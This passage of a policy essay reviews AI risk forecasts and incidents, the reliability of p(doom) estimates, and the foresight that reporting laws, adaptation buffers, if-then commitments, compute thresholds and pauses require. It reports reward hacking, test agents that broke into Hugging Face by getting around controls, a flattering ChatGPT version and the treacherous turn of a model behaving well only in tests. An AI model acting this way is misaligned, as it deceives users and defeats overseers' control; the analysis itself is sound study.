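"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) was more cautious about timing than many people in the field. It cited a survey at a security conference in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months, but it identified no publicly documented AI-based attack. It also warned that victims often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote a phishing email. By February 2026, security analyses by AI companies showed criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real operations.

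### The elections of 2024

The 2018 scenarios included fake videos of national leaders and personalised messages to voters in swing districts. Both were plausible, and a fake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, announcing a surrender appeared in 2022. As more than 60 countries prepared to vote in 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years and warned that AI would make them worse.

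Later studies found much less damage than people had feared. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in a database of AI use in that year's elections. In half of the 78 cases, nobody was trying to deceive voters. For instance, a candidate might use AI to translate a speech. In the rest, people could have made similar content cheaply without AI.

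Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied the 2024 American presidential election. *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024) reported no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the result, but there was little data on how such content affects voters. The researchers also thought AI-made disinformation had amplified other false claims and inflamed debate.

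The forecasters were right that AI would make convincing fakes easy to produce, but they wrongly assumed that a shortage of them had been holding propagandists back. People who want to believe something false about a candidate will often accept a crude edit or a misleading caption. Bengio and colleagues note that AI-written content can be as effective as human writing in experiments. But AI that only matches human propagandists adds little if they already produce more than voters can read.

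AI could affect later elections differently. AI that holds long, persuasive conversations with millions of voters would work differently from fake videos, so the 2024 results provide little evidence about its effects.

### A harm that few people listed

Many people now confide in chatbots, and some become dependent on them. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that a similar share had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, each figure comes to about 1.2 million people. Many of them would have been in distress without a chatbot, so these figures don't measure the harm it caused. But several American families have sued chatbot companies over the suicides of teenagers.

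None of the three sets of warnings included this harm. Brundage and colleagues considered only harms caused by attackers, and no attacker is involved when a user becomes dependent. They also explicitly left out the indirect effects of AI on society. Bostrom was thinking about much more powerful machines. Amodei and colleagues came closest in 2016. They warned about training a system on easily collected signs that the user is happy, which is a mechanism for this harm, but they didn't connect it to lonely or ill people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered people too much, and partly blamed its use of their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

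Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built a simple chatbot called ELIZA in the 1960s. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he described how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. His secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Raji and Dobbe also mention addiction to personalised content among the subtler failures of AI. So such harms were foreseeable, but they were missing from the lists that most shaped the debate about AI safety.

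The table scores all six cases.

| Harm | Kind | Mechanism | Particulars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that game their goals | Named in 2014 and 2016 | Named in 2016, but some models now recognise that they are breaking rules | None given |
| Agents that break into outside systems | Named in 2014 | Partly named; companies' own mistakes mostly missed | Happened in tests, where Bostrom expected good behaviour |
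| Fraud and impersonation | Named in 2018 | Named, including fake video calls | No scale given, and the true scale is unknown |
| AI-found software flaws | Named in 2018 | Named | Scenario had a criminal epidemic; researchers found the PHP flaws first |
| Disinformation that decides elections | Named, but no evidence of it in 2024 | Fakes appeared but added little | Fears for 2024 did not come true |
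| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Missed | Half named in 2016, without the harm | None given |

### Could the lists have failed?

Some predictions on a long list will come true by luck, as with the hopes and fears about the telephone. If each of the 19 types of misuse had a 20% chance of occurring, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would occur would be 1 − 0.8¹⁹, or about 99%. A few correct predictions are therefore weak evidence of foresight. It is more useful to know what share came true and whether any prediction could have been proved wrong.

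The 2018 list does reasonably well on that test, because parts of it have not come true so far. Its scenarios for physical attacks have been the least accurate. Armies now use drones in huge numbers, but nothing seems to have happened like the scenario in which a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a ministry and kills a politician. Brundage and colleagues had noted that robotics was advancing more slowly than other parts of AI.

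The 2016 list's prediction that reward hacking would grow could also have been wrong. Better AI might have understood people's intentions so well that reward hacking disappeared. This was a real possibility, since chatbots do usually grasp what an instruction means. Bostrom's list is the hardest to prove wrong, because it concerns machines that nobody has built and has no deadline.

A bigger weakness is that the lists gave no probabilities and little ranking. An official in 2018 with enough money to prepare for three of the 19 types of misuse would have had to choose mostly by guesswork, and might well have put fake election videos ahead of fraud. The problem has grown since then. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a review of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category. Adding another risk to such a list helps an official little unless somebody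 also estimates how likely and how severe it is.

### Did the warnings prevent anything?

A successful warning can look like a false one. Brundage and colleagues said what was likely "if adequate defenses are not developed", so if a harm never arrived, they may have been wrong, or people may have heeded the warning.

The 2024 elections are the best candidate for a case where precautions prevented the harm. In February 2024, twenty technology companies agreed to work against deceptive AI content, and governments and journalists were watching for it. These efforts probably stopped some fakes, but they don't seem to have been the main reason for the quiet year. Kapoor and Narayanan found that ordinary methods were cheap and worked about as well as AI, which suggests that propagandists had little demand for AI fakes anyway.

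In the case of PHP, researchers may have prevented a much worse outcome by discovering the problem early. It is hard to credit the 2018 report with that, since companies had commercial reasons to look for flaws anyway.

Reward hacking is the opposite case, in which people had an accurate warning for ten years and still didn't prevent the harm. People who were well placed to act knew about the problem. Dario Amodei, who was first author on the 2016 paper and co-wrote the 2018 report, now runs Anthropic. His 2016 paper suggested isolating agents from their reward signal and planting weak spots as alarms. OpenAI says it has invested significantly in finding and fixing reward hacks. Foresight let researchers start work on the problem early, but they still have no general solution, and their companies have meanwhile built much more capable agents.

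### Much stronger systems

The harms so far come from systems that people could still switch off. In an essay for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher John Danaher explains that the worst failures Bostrom describes require an AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to overcome all opposition. No system in 2026 had that much power. OpenAI, for example, stopped its agents, quarantined the main model and rebuilt the damaged systems.

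People draw opposite lessons from such incidents. OpenAI called the July break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot", and it shows that capable agents can get around controls without being told to. A sceptic can reply that the agents were clumsy, gained nothing and were caught. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) similarly argues that catastrophe requires a great deal to go consistently wrong.

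It is also unclear whether more capable models act more responsibly. The newest of Anthropic's three models behaved best, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled incidents. The OpenAI model that behaved worst was one of the company's most capable.

The treacherous turn makes good test results especially hard to interpret, because a system hiding its aims would also behave well in a test. Suppose a dangerous model would pass a safety test 90% of the time and a safe one 95% of the time. An official who starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is dangerous should lower it only to about 9.5% if the model passes. A failure is more informative and would raise her suspicion to about 18%.

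The incidents of 2026 are fairly good evidence that future agents will also look for loopholes, since this behaviour has persisted across ten years of very different systems despite a lot of effort to remove it. They are much weaker evidence about how much damage such agents could do, which depends on how capable the agents become and how well people can contain them.

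## Whether the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe can guide policy

AI agents have broken into real companies often enough for people to start counting the incidents, but there are no past human extinctions to count. Many arguments about AI policy still depend on how likely extinction is, a probability known in the field as "p(doom)". *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not base policy on these estimates.

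Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is narrower than Deutsch's. They accept in principle that a one-off event can be given a probability, and they don't mind if companies or academics use such estimates. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores or effects on jobs, since someone who has predicted several milestones well will probably do well on the next ones. But they think the definitions often make milestones too easy to reach. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined intelligence by results in graduate exams, which they thought could not even show whether AI would replace workers.

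### Where a probability could come from

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should have to justify the probabilities they base policy on, because a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of disputed beliefs that a reasonable person could reject. A ban on open-weight models, for instance, would take something valuable away from many companies and researchers. A government that justified the ban by a 10% chance of extinction would have to show them how it arrived at that figure. It could draw on past cases, a tested theory or the judgement of someone with a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these works for AI.

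An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The choice of which drivers count as similar, called the reference class, might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For AI extinction, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these helps much in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

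For asteroids, theory makes up for the lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers can estimate how often one would occur by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. AI forecasters have no theory of that quality. Some guess how many computations a human brain performs and assume that human-level AI will need about as many. Even a correct guess would not tell them whether people could control such an AI.

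Even plenty of data on small disasters would not be enough to reliably estimate the chance of an unprecedented one. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which attacks become less frequent along a neat line as the number of deaths rises. Extending the line to the whole human race gives a chance of 3 in a billion that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the death tolls in the data differ by a factor of about a thousand, and the line has to be extended to a death toll ten million times larger than the largest of them. A slight downward bend in the line would make the estimate a thousand times smaller. AI has caused too few deaths for anyone to draw such a line.

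The remaining way to estimate the probability is by judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor take their figures from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. Its participants estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

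The median estimates of the AI experts and the superforecasters differ by a factor of only eight, but the experts' upper quartile is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that discussion over four months did little to narrow the gap. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since no result would embarrass them any time soon.

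Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons participants gave and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might come up with. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everybody.

The wording of a survey question can affect the answer even more than the choice of respondents. titotal describes a survey in which college graduates gave a median chance of 2% that AI causes extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers first mentioned some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked people to fill in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. Experts may be harder to sway than these members of the public, but an official who commissioned such a survey could greatly change the result by choosing the wording.

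### What a track record can show

If forecasters can't explain their numbers, perhaps the official can trust those who have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no realistic record would reveal who is good at judging very rare events. They show this for the Brier score and for the log score, which Metaculus uses. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

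log score = ln *p* if the event happens, and ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't

The logarithmic score is never above zero, and higher is better. A forecast of 80% scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0% scores minus infinity if the event happens, and the forecaster's average score then stays at minus infinity however good their other forecasts are.

Now suppose that two forecasters, F and G, each answer a different set of questions, and that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below a floor, *ε*, of 1%. If the true chance is one in a million, she says 1%. F is clearly better, but the scores take a very long time to show it:

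1. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below *ε*, which make up a share *ε* of all events.
2. On such an event, G's expected Brier score is worse by (*ε* − *p*)², which averages *ε*²/3 as *p* runs from 0 to *ε*. A similar calculation for the log score gives about *ε*/4.
3. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is therefore only *ε*³/3 with the Brier score, or about 0.00000033, and *ε*²/4 with the log score, or 0.000025.
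4. Scores vary from event to event, with a variance of roughly 0.1, so the average of *N* scores has a random error of about √(0.1/*N*).
5. This error is smaller than F's advantage only when *N* is larger than 0.1 divided by the square of the advantage.

Squaring the advantage turns *ε*² into *ε*⁴ and *ε*³ into *ε*⁶, so *N* is proportional to 1/*ε*⁴ for the log score and 1/*ε*⁶ for the Brier score. With a floor of 1%, *N* is about 160 million forecasts for the log score and 900 billion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor round these to a hundred million and a trillion, and conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

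That conclusion is too strong, because it depends on giving F and G different questions. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical on 99% of them and most of the noise cancels out. Roughly 100,000 questions are then enough with either score, and the two forecasters' scores differ on only about 1,000 of those. G's forecasts imply that about ten of those 1,000 events will happen, but about five do.

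Large errors show up even sooner. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if the 1% forecasts were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none.

Researchers could find out who overestimates rare events in general if they asked enough questions about things like dam failures, but they couldn't find out whether skill at judging those events carries over to AI. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, most people would not start preparing. The tournament's results don't settle this, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of extinction.

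Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. titotal adds that modesty can inflate estimates of small risks. Someone who knows nothing about the Yellowstone supervolcano might put the chance of a huge eruption in the next 50 years at 5%, because 1% sounds overconfident, while the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

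Another of their reasons is less convincing. They argue that the log score penalises a forecast of zero so heavily that forecasters with only a vague idea of the risk will report the high end of their range. More exactly, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the average. Someone who can't decide between 2% and one in a million should say about 1%. But a government should also use 1% to minimise its average costs, so the estimate isn't inflated for that purpose.

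### Deciding without a number

In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander argues that people who refuse to give numbers mostly make themselves harder to understand. An expert might use "very unlikely" both for people reaching Pluto by 2050 and for their reaching the Andromeda galaxy, though the second is far less likely. He also argues that giving a number doesn't imply special knowledge. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin biased in an unknown direction. The number describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone can ask how much evidence is behind it. He puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2100 at 20%, down from the 33% in his reply to Cowen.

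Narayanan and Kapoor could accept nearly all of this, because they want a justification for the people a policy would burden, not just clear communication. But a government can't avoid the problem by declining to name a probability. If it refuses to buy a $1 billion safeguard against a $50 billion attack, it is acting as if the chance of the attack were below 2%.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have implicit numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They remark that this is about a thousand times too high for the label, which would put the limit for optimists at around 0.015%. That is a definition, not a forecast, but they probably had some idea of a reasonable estimate when they chose it.

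They also say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know this if the risk is so uncertain. Part of their answer is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. Another part, which they developed in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is that the effects of the policies are also uncertain, including whether they would help or harm. That is a good argument against confidence in restrictions, but it applies equally to confidence that restrictions would backfire.

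Whether a given probability of extinction justifies a policy depends on how much the policy would reduce it. Suppose, using invented figures, that limits on AI development would cost $500 billion, and that the government values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, so extinction would cost $8 quadrillion. If the limits would remove a fifth of the risk, they are worth the money whenever the risk is above about 0.03%. Both medians from the tournament are far above that, so the disagreement between experts and superforecasters doesn't affect the decision. If the limits would remove only 1/500 of the risk, the threshold rises to about 3%. The experts' median is close to that threshold, and the superforecasters' median is far below it. If the limits would make extinction more likely, no estimate of the risk can justify them.

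Tokson disputes the standard of justification that bars governments from acting on beliefs that reasonable people reject. He argues that this standard would require governments to abandon a large share of existing law. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when experts could only estimate or guess at the risks. Tokson admits that the uncertainty about AI is greater than in his examples.

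He relies on one number that looks unreliable. By his account, a majority of AI experts in a recent survey put the chance that advanced AI will lead to human extinction or an equivalent outcome at 10% or more. In the 2022 tournament, only about a quarter of the AI experts put the chance at 12% or more.

Tokson also thinks forecasters can find reference classes if they break extinction into steps. They can estimate the chance that AI surpasses people in general by looking at the areas where it already has, such as chess and Go. They can estimate the chance that its goals conflict with ours by looking at systems that have misbehaved, like one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it. To judge what might happen next, they can look at the many species that humans have wiped out. They then multiply the probabilities.

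Breaking the probability into steps makes the reasoning easier to inspect, which partly provides the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. The result is still very uncertain, because errors in the steps multiply too. If three steps have chances of 50%, 20% and 10%, the product is 1%. If each chance could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the product could be anything from about 0.1% to 8%.

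The steps may also be related. titotal recalls that in 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which he went on to win, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. A candidate strong enough to survive the early stages is more likely to survive the later ones. Similarly, an AI clever enough to escape control may also be better at every later step.

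By 2026 the two sides were closer than they sounded. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but say it needs a stronger justification when it restricts people not directly responsible for the harm or when it bypasses normal lawmaking. They consider voluntary testing of models before release fairly mild. Tokson could agree with that and still want a lower standard of justification for the stricter measures.

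### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the reward for believing would be infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in some arguments about AI. If the loss from extinction includes the value of everyone who might have lived afterwards, it is so large that even a minuscule probability of extinction outweighs every other concern.

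*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* repeats a standard reply to Pascal, that there are many possible gods and one of them might punish believers and reward atheists. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, extend this to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises an enormous reward for a small payment. They think people can discount a tiny chance of a huge reward if refusing it would leave them with many similar chances of rewards they haven't thought of. The same goes for AI policy when the probabilities are tiny. A limit on AI might prevent extinction in one far-fetched story and cause it in another, such as by stopping people from building an AI that would have prevented a pandemic.

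But the comparison with Pascal works only if the probability is tiny. The post *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* suggests that one in ten billion might be small enough, that one in a hundred isn't, and that people are wrong to dismiss a risk of one in a thousand as Pascalian. The superforecasters' median of 0.38%, or nearly four in a thousand, is far too high for the comparison to apply.

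Official calculations also don't have to count future people. With only the 8 billion people alive now, a 0.38% chance of extinction means an expected loss of about 30 million lives, which would matter to any government. A 1 in 30 million chance means about 270 lives, and a 1 in 10 billion chance means less than one. But if the calculation includes 10 quadrillion future people, even a 1 in 10 billion chance means an expected loss of a million lives. So the Pascalian results come mainly from choosing to include such large stakes.

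Whether a risk justifies an action also depends on the chance that the action averts it, which the LessWrong discussion *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* distinguishes from the size of the risk. Even if the risk were 20%, one person's chance of averting it might be one in a billion. A government has a much better chance, so the Pascal's mugging objection is weaker against public policy than against a career choice.

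None of this fully answers Narayanan and Kapoor, because they would still object if the number were large. At 1%, the expected loss already seems to justify drastic measures, and they don't want governments to take them because of a 1% that nobody can explain. The post *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues more modestly that a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and some precautions. An official could accept this without accepting a halt to AI development, since research costs much less and hardly restricts anyone.

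### Belief and plausibility

A single probability also leaves out how much the forecaster doesn't know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends two further measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. They are belief, which is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

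Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star, two are blank, and you know nothing about the other three. How likely are you to roll a star?

| Measure | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 1/6 | One side certainly has a star |
| Probability | 1/3 | One of the three sides you have seen has a star |
| Plausibility | 4/6 | Only two sides are certainly blank |

You get 1/3 by assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. If you assume instead that each hidden side is as likely to have a star as not, you get 5/12. Belief and plausibility don't require an assumption about the hidden sides, and the gap between them shows how much you don't know.

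For AI, Lohn proposes that experts divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is then *C*, plausibility is *C* + *I*, and the matching probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*). An expert would report a probability of 25% whether she assigned 25% to *C*, 75% to *N* and nothing to *I*, or 0.1% to *C*, 0.3% to *N* and 99.6% to *I*. The plausibility would be 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

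Lohn applies this to an earlier study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a group of worried experts put it at 25%. Both groups could have had the same belief, 0.05%, and differed only over the evidence against a catastrophe and how much they thought they didn't know. This is mathematically possible, but the groups' own explanations suggest it isn't what happened. The worried experts pointed out that more intelligent species had driven others to extinction, while the sceptics pointed out that sweeping changes tend to be slow. So they probably disagreed about the evidence on both sides, but nobody had asked them the questions that would show how much.

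Lohn's practical advice is that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Suppose two advisers both put the chance of the $50 billion cyberattack at 1%. On that number alone, the official would reject the $1 billion safeguard, because its threshold is 2%. Their fuller answers are very different:

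| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief to plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% to 1% |
| Second adviser | 0.1% | 9.9% | 90% | 0.1% to 90.1% |

If she trusts the first adviser, she can reject the safeguard and turn to something else. The second adviser has given her a reason to pay for tests before she decides, and perhaps for a stopgap in the meantime. An adviser could say much the same with probabilities, for instance "about 1%, but next year's tests could move it to 40%". Many advisers don't say this unless asked, but asking takes little effort.

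The method works less well when the official has to combine several opinions. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another, working independently, is 20% certain. If the remainder of each expert's judgment represents ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the remainder represents evidence against a catastrophe, it is only 3 or 4%, depending on which rule the analyst uses for conflicting evidence. Lohn acknowledges that these rules can give strange results and that the inputs are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". Experts have also had much less practice with belief and plausibility than with probabilities.

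Plausibility is also a weak guide to action because it is high for any harm that nobody has found evidence against, including harms that nobody has looked into. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI could produce alarmingly high figures, which might motivate governments to do more. However, an official who set her budget by plausibility alone would give priority to the least-studied dangers.

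## How much foresight different policies need

Some policies require much less prediction than others, so an official who distrusts every published probability of catastrophe can still act. She can make companies report accidents without any view of when AI will become dangerous, but she would need such a view to justify halting AI development.

### Reporting and resilience

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Neither rule requires anyone to predict when AI will gain a particular ability or who will misuse it.

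The law still relies on a forecast, because legislators had to decide in advance which incidents count. A loss of control over a model counts if it kills or injures someone, so a break-in that hurts nobody might not count. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, which excludes emotional dependence on chatbots. Reporting fails if nobody listed that kind of harm, or if the first reported incident is the catastrophe itself.

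General resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover from it, also needs little foresight. A hospital with offline copies of its records can recover from a hacker, a fire or a faulty software update without having predicted which would come. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks and also recommend policies that reduce uncertainty. One of their examples is the regulation that followed the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply, whether a person or a program caused the move.

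Resilience fails if the harm is much larger or faster than people prepared for. Offline records won't keep a hospital running for long if the power grid is down too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to spread slowly and its risks to come mainly from deployment rather than development. The break-in at Hugging Face is a counterexample to the claim about deployment, since OpenAI was still testing the models responsible. But the damage was small, and one incident doesn't show that most risks will arise this way.

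### Defences prepared before an ability spreads

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that governments use "adaptation buffers". The first AI system with a dangerous ability usually belongs to one of a few rich companies, and the ability takes time to become cheap and widely available. Defenders can use this time, the buffer, to fix software or strengthen networks.

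With this approach, the official can wait for tests to show the ability instead of predicting when it will first appear, but she still has to predict how long the buffer will last. Suppose a company spends $500 million on the first model that can break into a well-defended hospital network, and a criminal gang can afford $5 million. If training becomes 2 to 6 times more efficient each year, the range that Bengio and colleagues could not rule out, the gang will be able to train an equally good model after 2.6 to 6.6 years. A three-year project to harden hospital networks would be ready in time unless efficiency improved at close to the top rate in that range.

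However, the gang doesn't need to train a model if it can download one. The open-weight Kimi K3 occasionally completed an attack on a simulated company network in tests only about three months after Claude Mythos Preview first completed one. The tests may not have been equally hard, but they suggest that defenders have months rather than years before a model with similar abilities can be downloaded. The official has to predict what developers will release as well as what they will be able to build, because the policy fails if they release a capable model before the defences are ready.

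### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure once AI reaches a capability threshold. Holden Karnofsky explained the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In one of his examples, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that users can't easily get that help. People can accept this commitment whether they expect such a model in two years or twenty, because nobody has to apply the safeguard until a model has the ability.

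Several AI companies have made such promises. METR's *Common Elements*, which compares the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, quotes a pledge not to develop or deploy a model if the developer can't keep the model's risks below the thresholds. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* finds that these frameworks have "weak teeth", since they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who makes the decision.

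If-then commitments fail if the danger comes from an ability that nobody thought to test for or that the tests miss. Sarma and colleagues also doubt that governments should commit to automatic responses. AI has passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on tests meant to stay hard for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think a threshold is hard to specify in advance and that people will argue about what it means once a model crosses it. They would use thresholds only to prompt a new assessment. This avoids a bad response to a badly chosen threshold but makes the commitment much weaker, because a company that has promised only to reassess can always decide to carry on.

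Companies also rewrite their commitments. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Revisions let the company correct outdated thresholds, but outsiders can't be sure that today's threshold will still apply when a model reaches it.

### Forecasts inside the commitments

An if-then commitment works only if the safeguard is ready when a model crosses the threshold. If the safeguard takes a year to build and the company starts only then, people spend a year without protection. So companies need to forecast when a model will cross the threshold, unless they build the safeguard well in advance.

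The European Union has made such forecasts part of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code divide each major risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain their assumptions. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Commission is also considering using forecasts that combine estimates from across the industry.

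A company knows its own plans better than outsiders do, so its forecasts could be more accurate. But it has a reason to give a late date if an early one would attract more scrutiny. Regulators could discourage this by publishing the estimates and scoring them afterwards. This would take skilled staff, and the independent experts who led the drafting of the code doubted that the EU had enough. They warned that nobody at the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, had the job of following the frontier of AI development, and they asked for a foresight unit.

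In November 2026 Anthropic used a forecast to decide that it had met one of its own thresholds, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company had first told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones. According to a document from the day before, Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

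Anthropic's decision has some outside support, since METR had estimated a few days earlier that the company's progress had roughly doubled. Acting on expected progress also gives a company more time to prepare than waiting until a finished model shows the ability. But outsiders can't check an expectation as easily as a test result. A company that wanted to avoid a safeguard could say that it expected slower progress, and nobody could show at the time that it was wrong. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing its forecast with dates and probabilities.

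### Thresholds in computing power

Laws often use the amount of computation used to train a model as a proxy for its abilities, because developers can estimate it before training starts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two examples. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). In the United States, Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in 2023, set a threshold of 10²⁶ for reporting to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

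Legislators who choose a computing-power threshold have to predict that computing power will remain a good guide to danger for as long as the law is in force, though they don't have to predict when a dangerous model will arrive. Computing power has already become a less reliable guide than it was.

The experts who led the drafting of the EU code assumed that its strictest part would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. When the AI Act passed, only a handful of models exceeded the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. By the time the code was ready in 2025, the experts cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years, so the threshold might soon no longer separate the most advanced models from the rest.

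Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in models increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power when it answers. A threshold for training doesn't count this additional computing power. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, concludes that rules based only on the scale of training are likely to be incomplete.

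Training has become more efficient too. The AI Act came into force in August 2024. If efficiency has improved by a factor of 2 to 6 each year since then, a developer in December 2026 could match an August 2024 model with between a fifth and a sixty-fifth of the computing power. A model well below the threshold could therefore have abilities that only models above it had in 2024.

So the EU's threshold is becoming too low to pick out only the most advanced models, because many less advanced ones now exceed it. It is also becoming too high to catch every model with the abilities that worried legislators in 2024. The experts recommended updating the number, which needs to stay accurate for only a year if regulators can revise it annually. They also recommended letting companies contest their classification and exploring thresholds based partly on what models can do.

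### Limits and pauses

A limit on AI development needs the most foresight, because it has large downsides from the first day. In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause would have been worthwhile only if dangerous systems were close, six months of work could make them safer, and all the leading developers took part.

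The leading developers carried on, and their next models did not cause a catastrophe, so a pause in 2023 turned out not to be needed to prevent one from those models. It might still have given researchers more time to prepare for later ones. A government that pauses development too early deprives people of the benefits of AI for little gain in safety, but if it waits too long, the harm may already have happened. A pause also fails if developers in other countries use the time to catch up.

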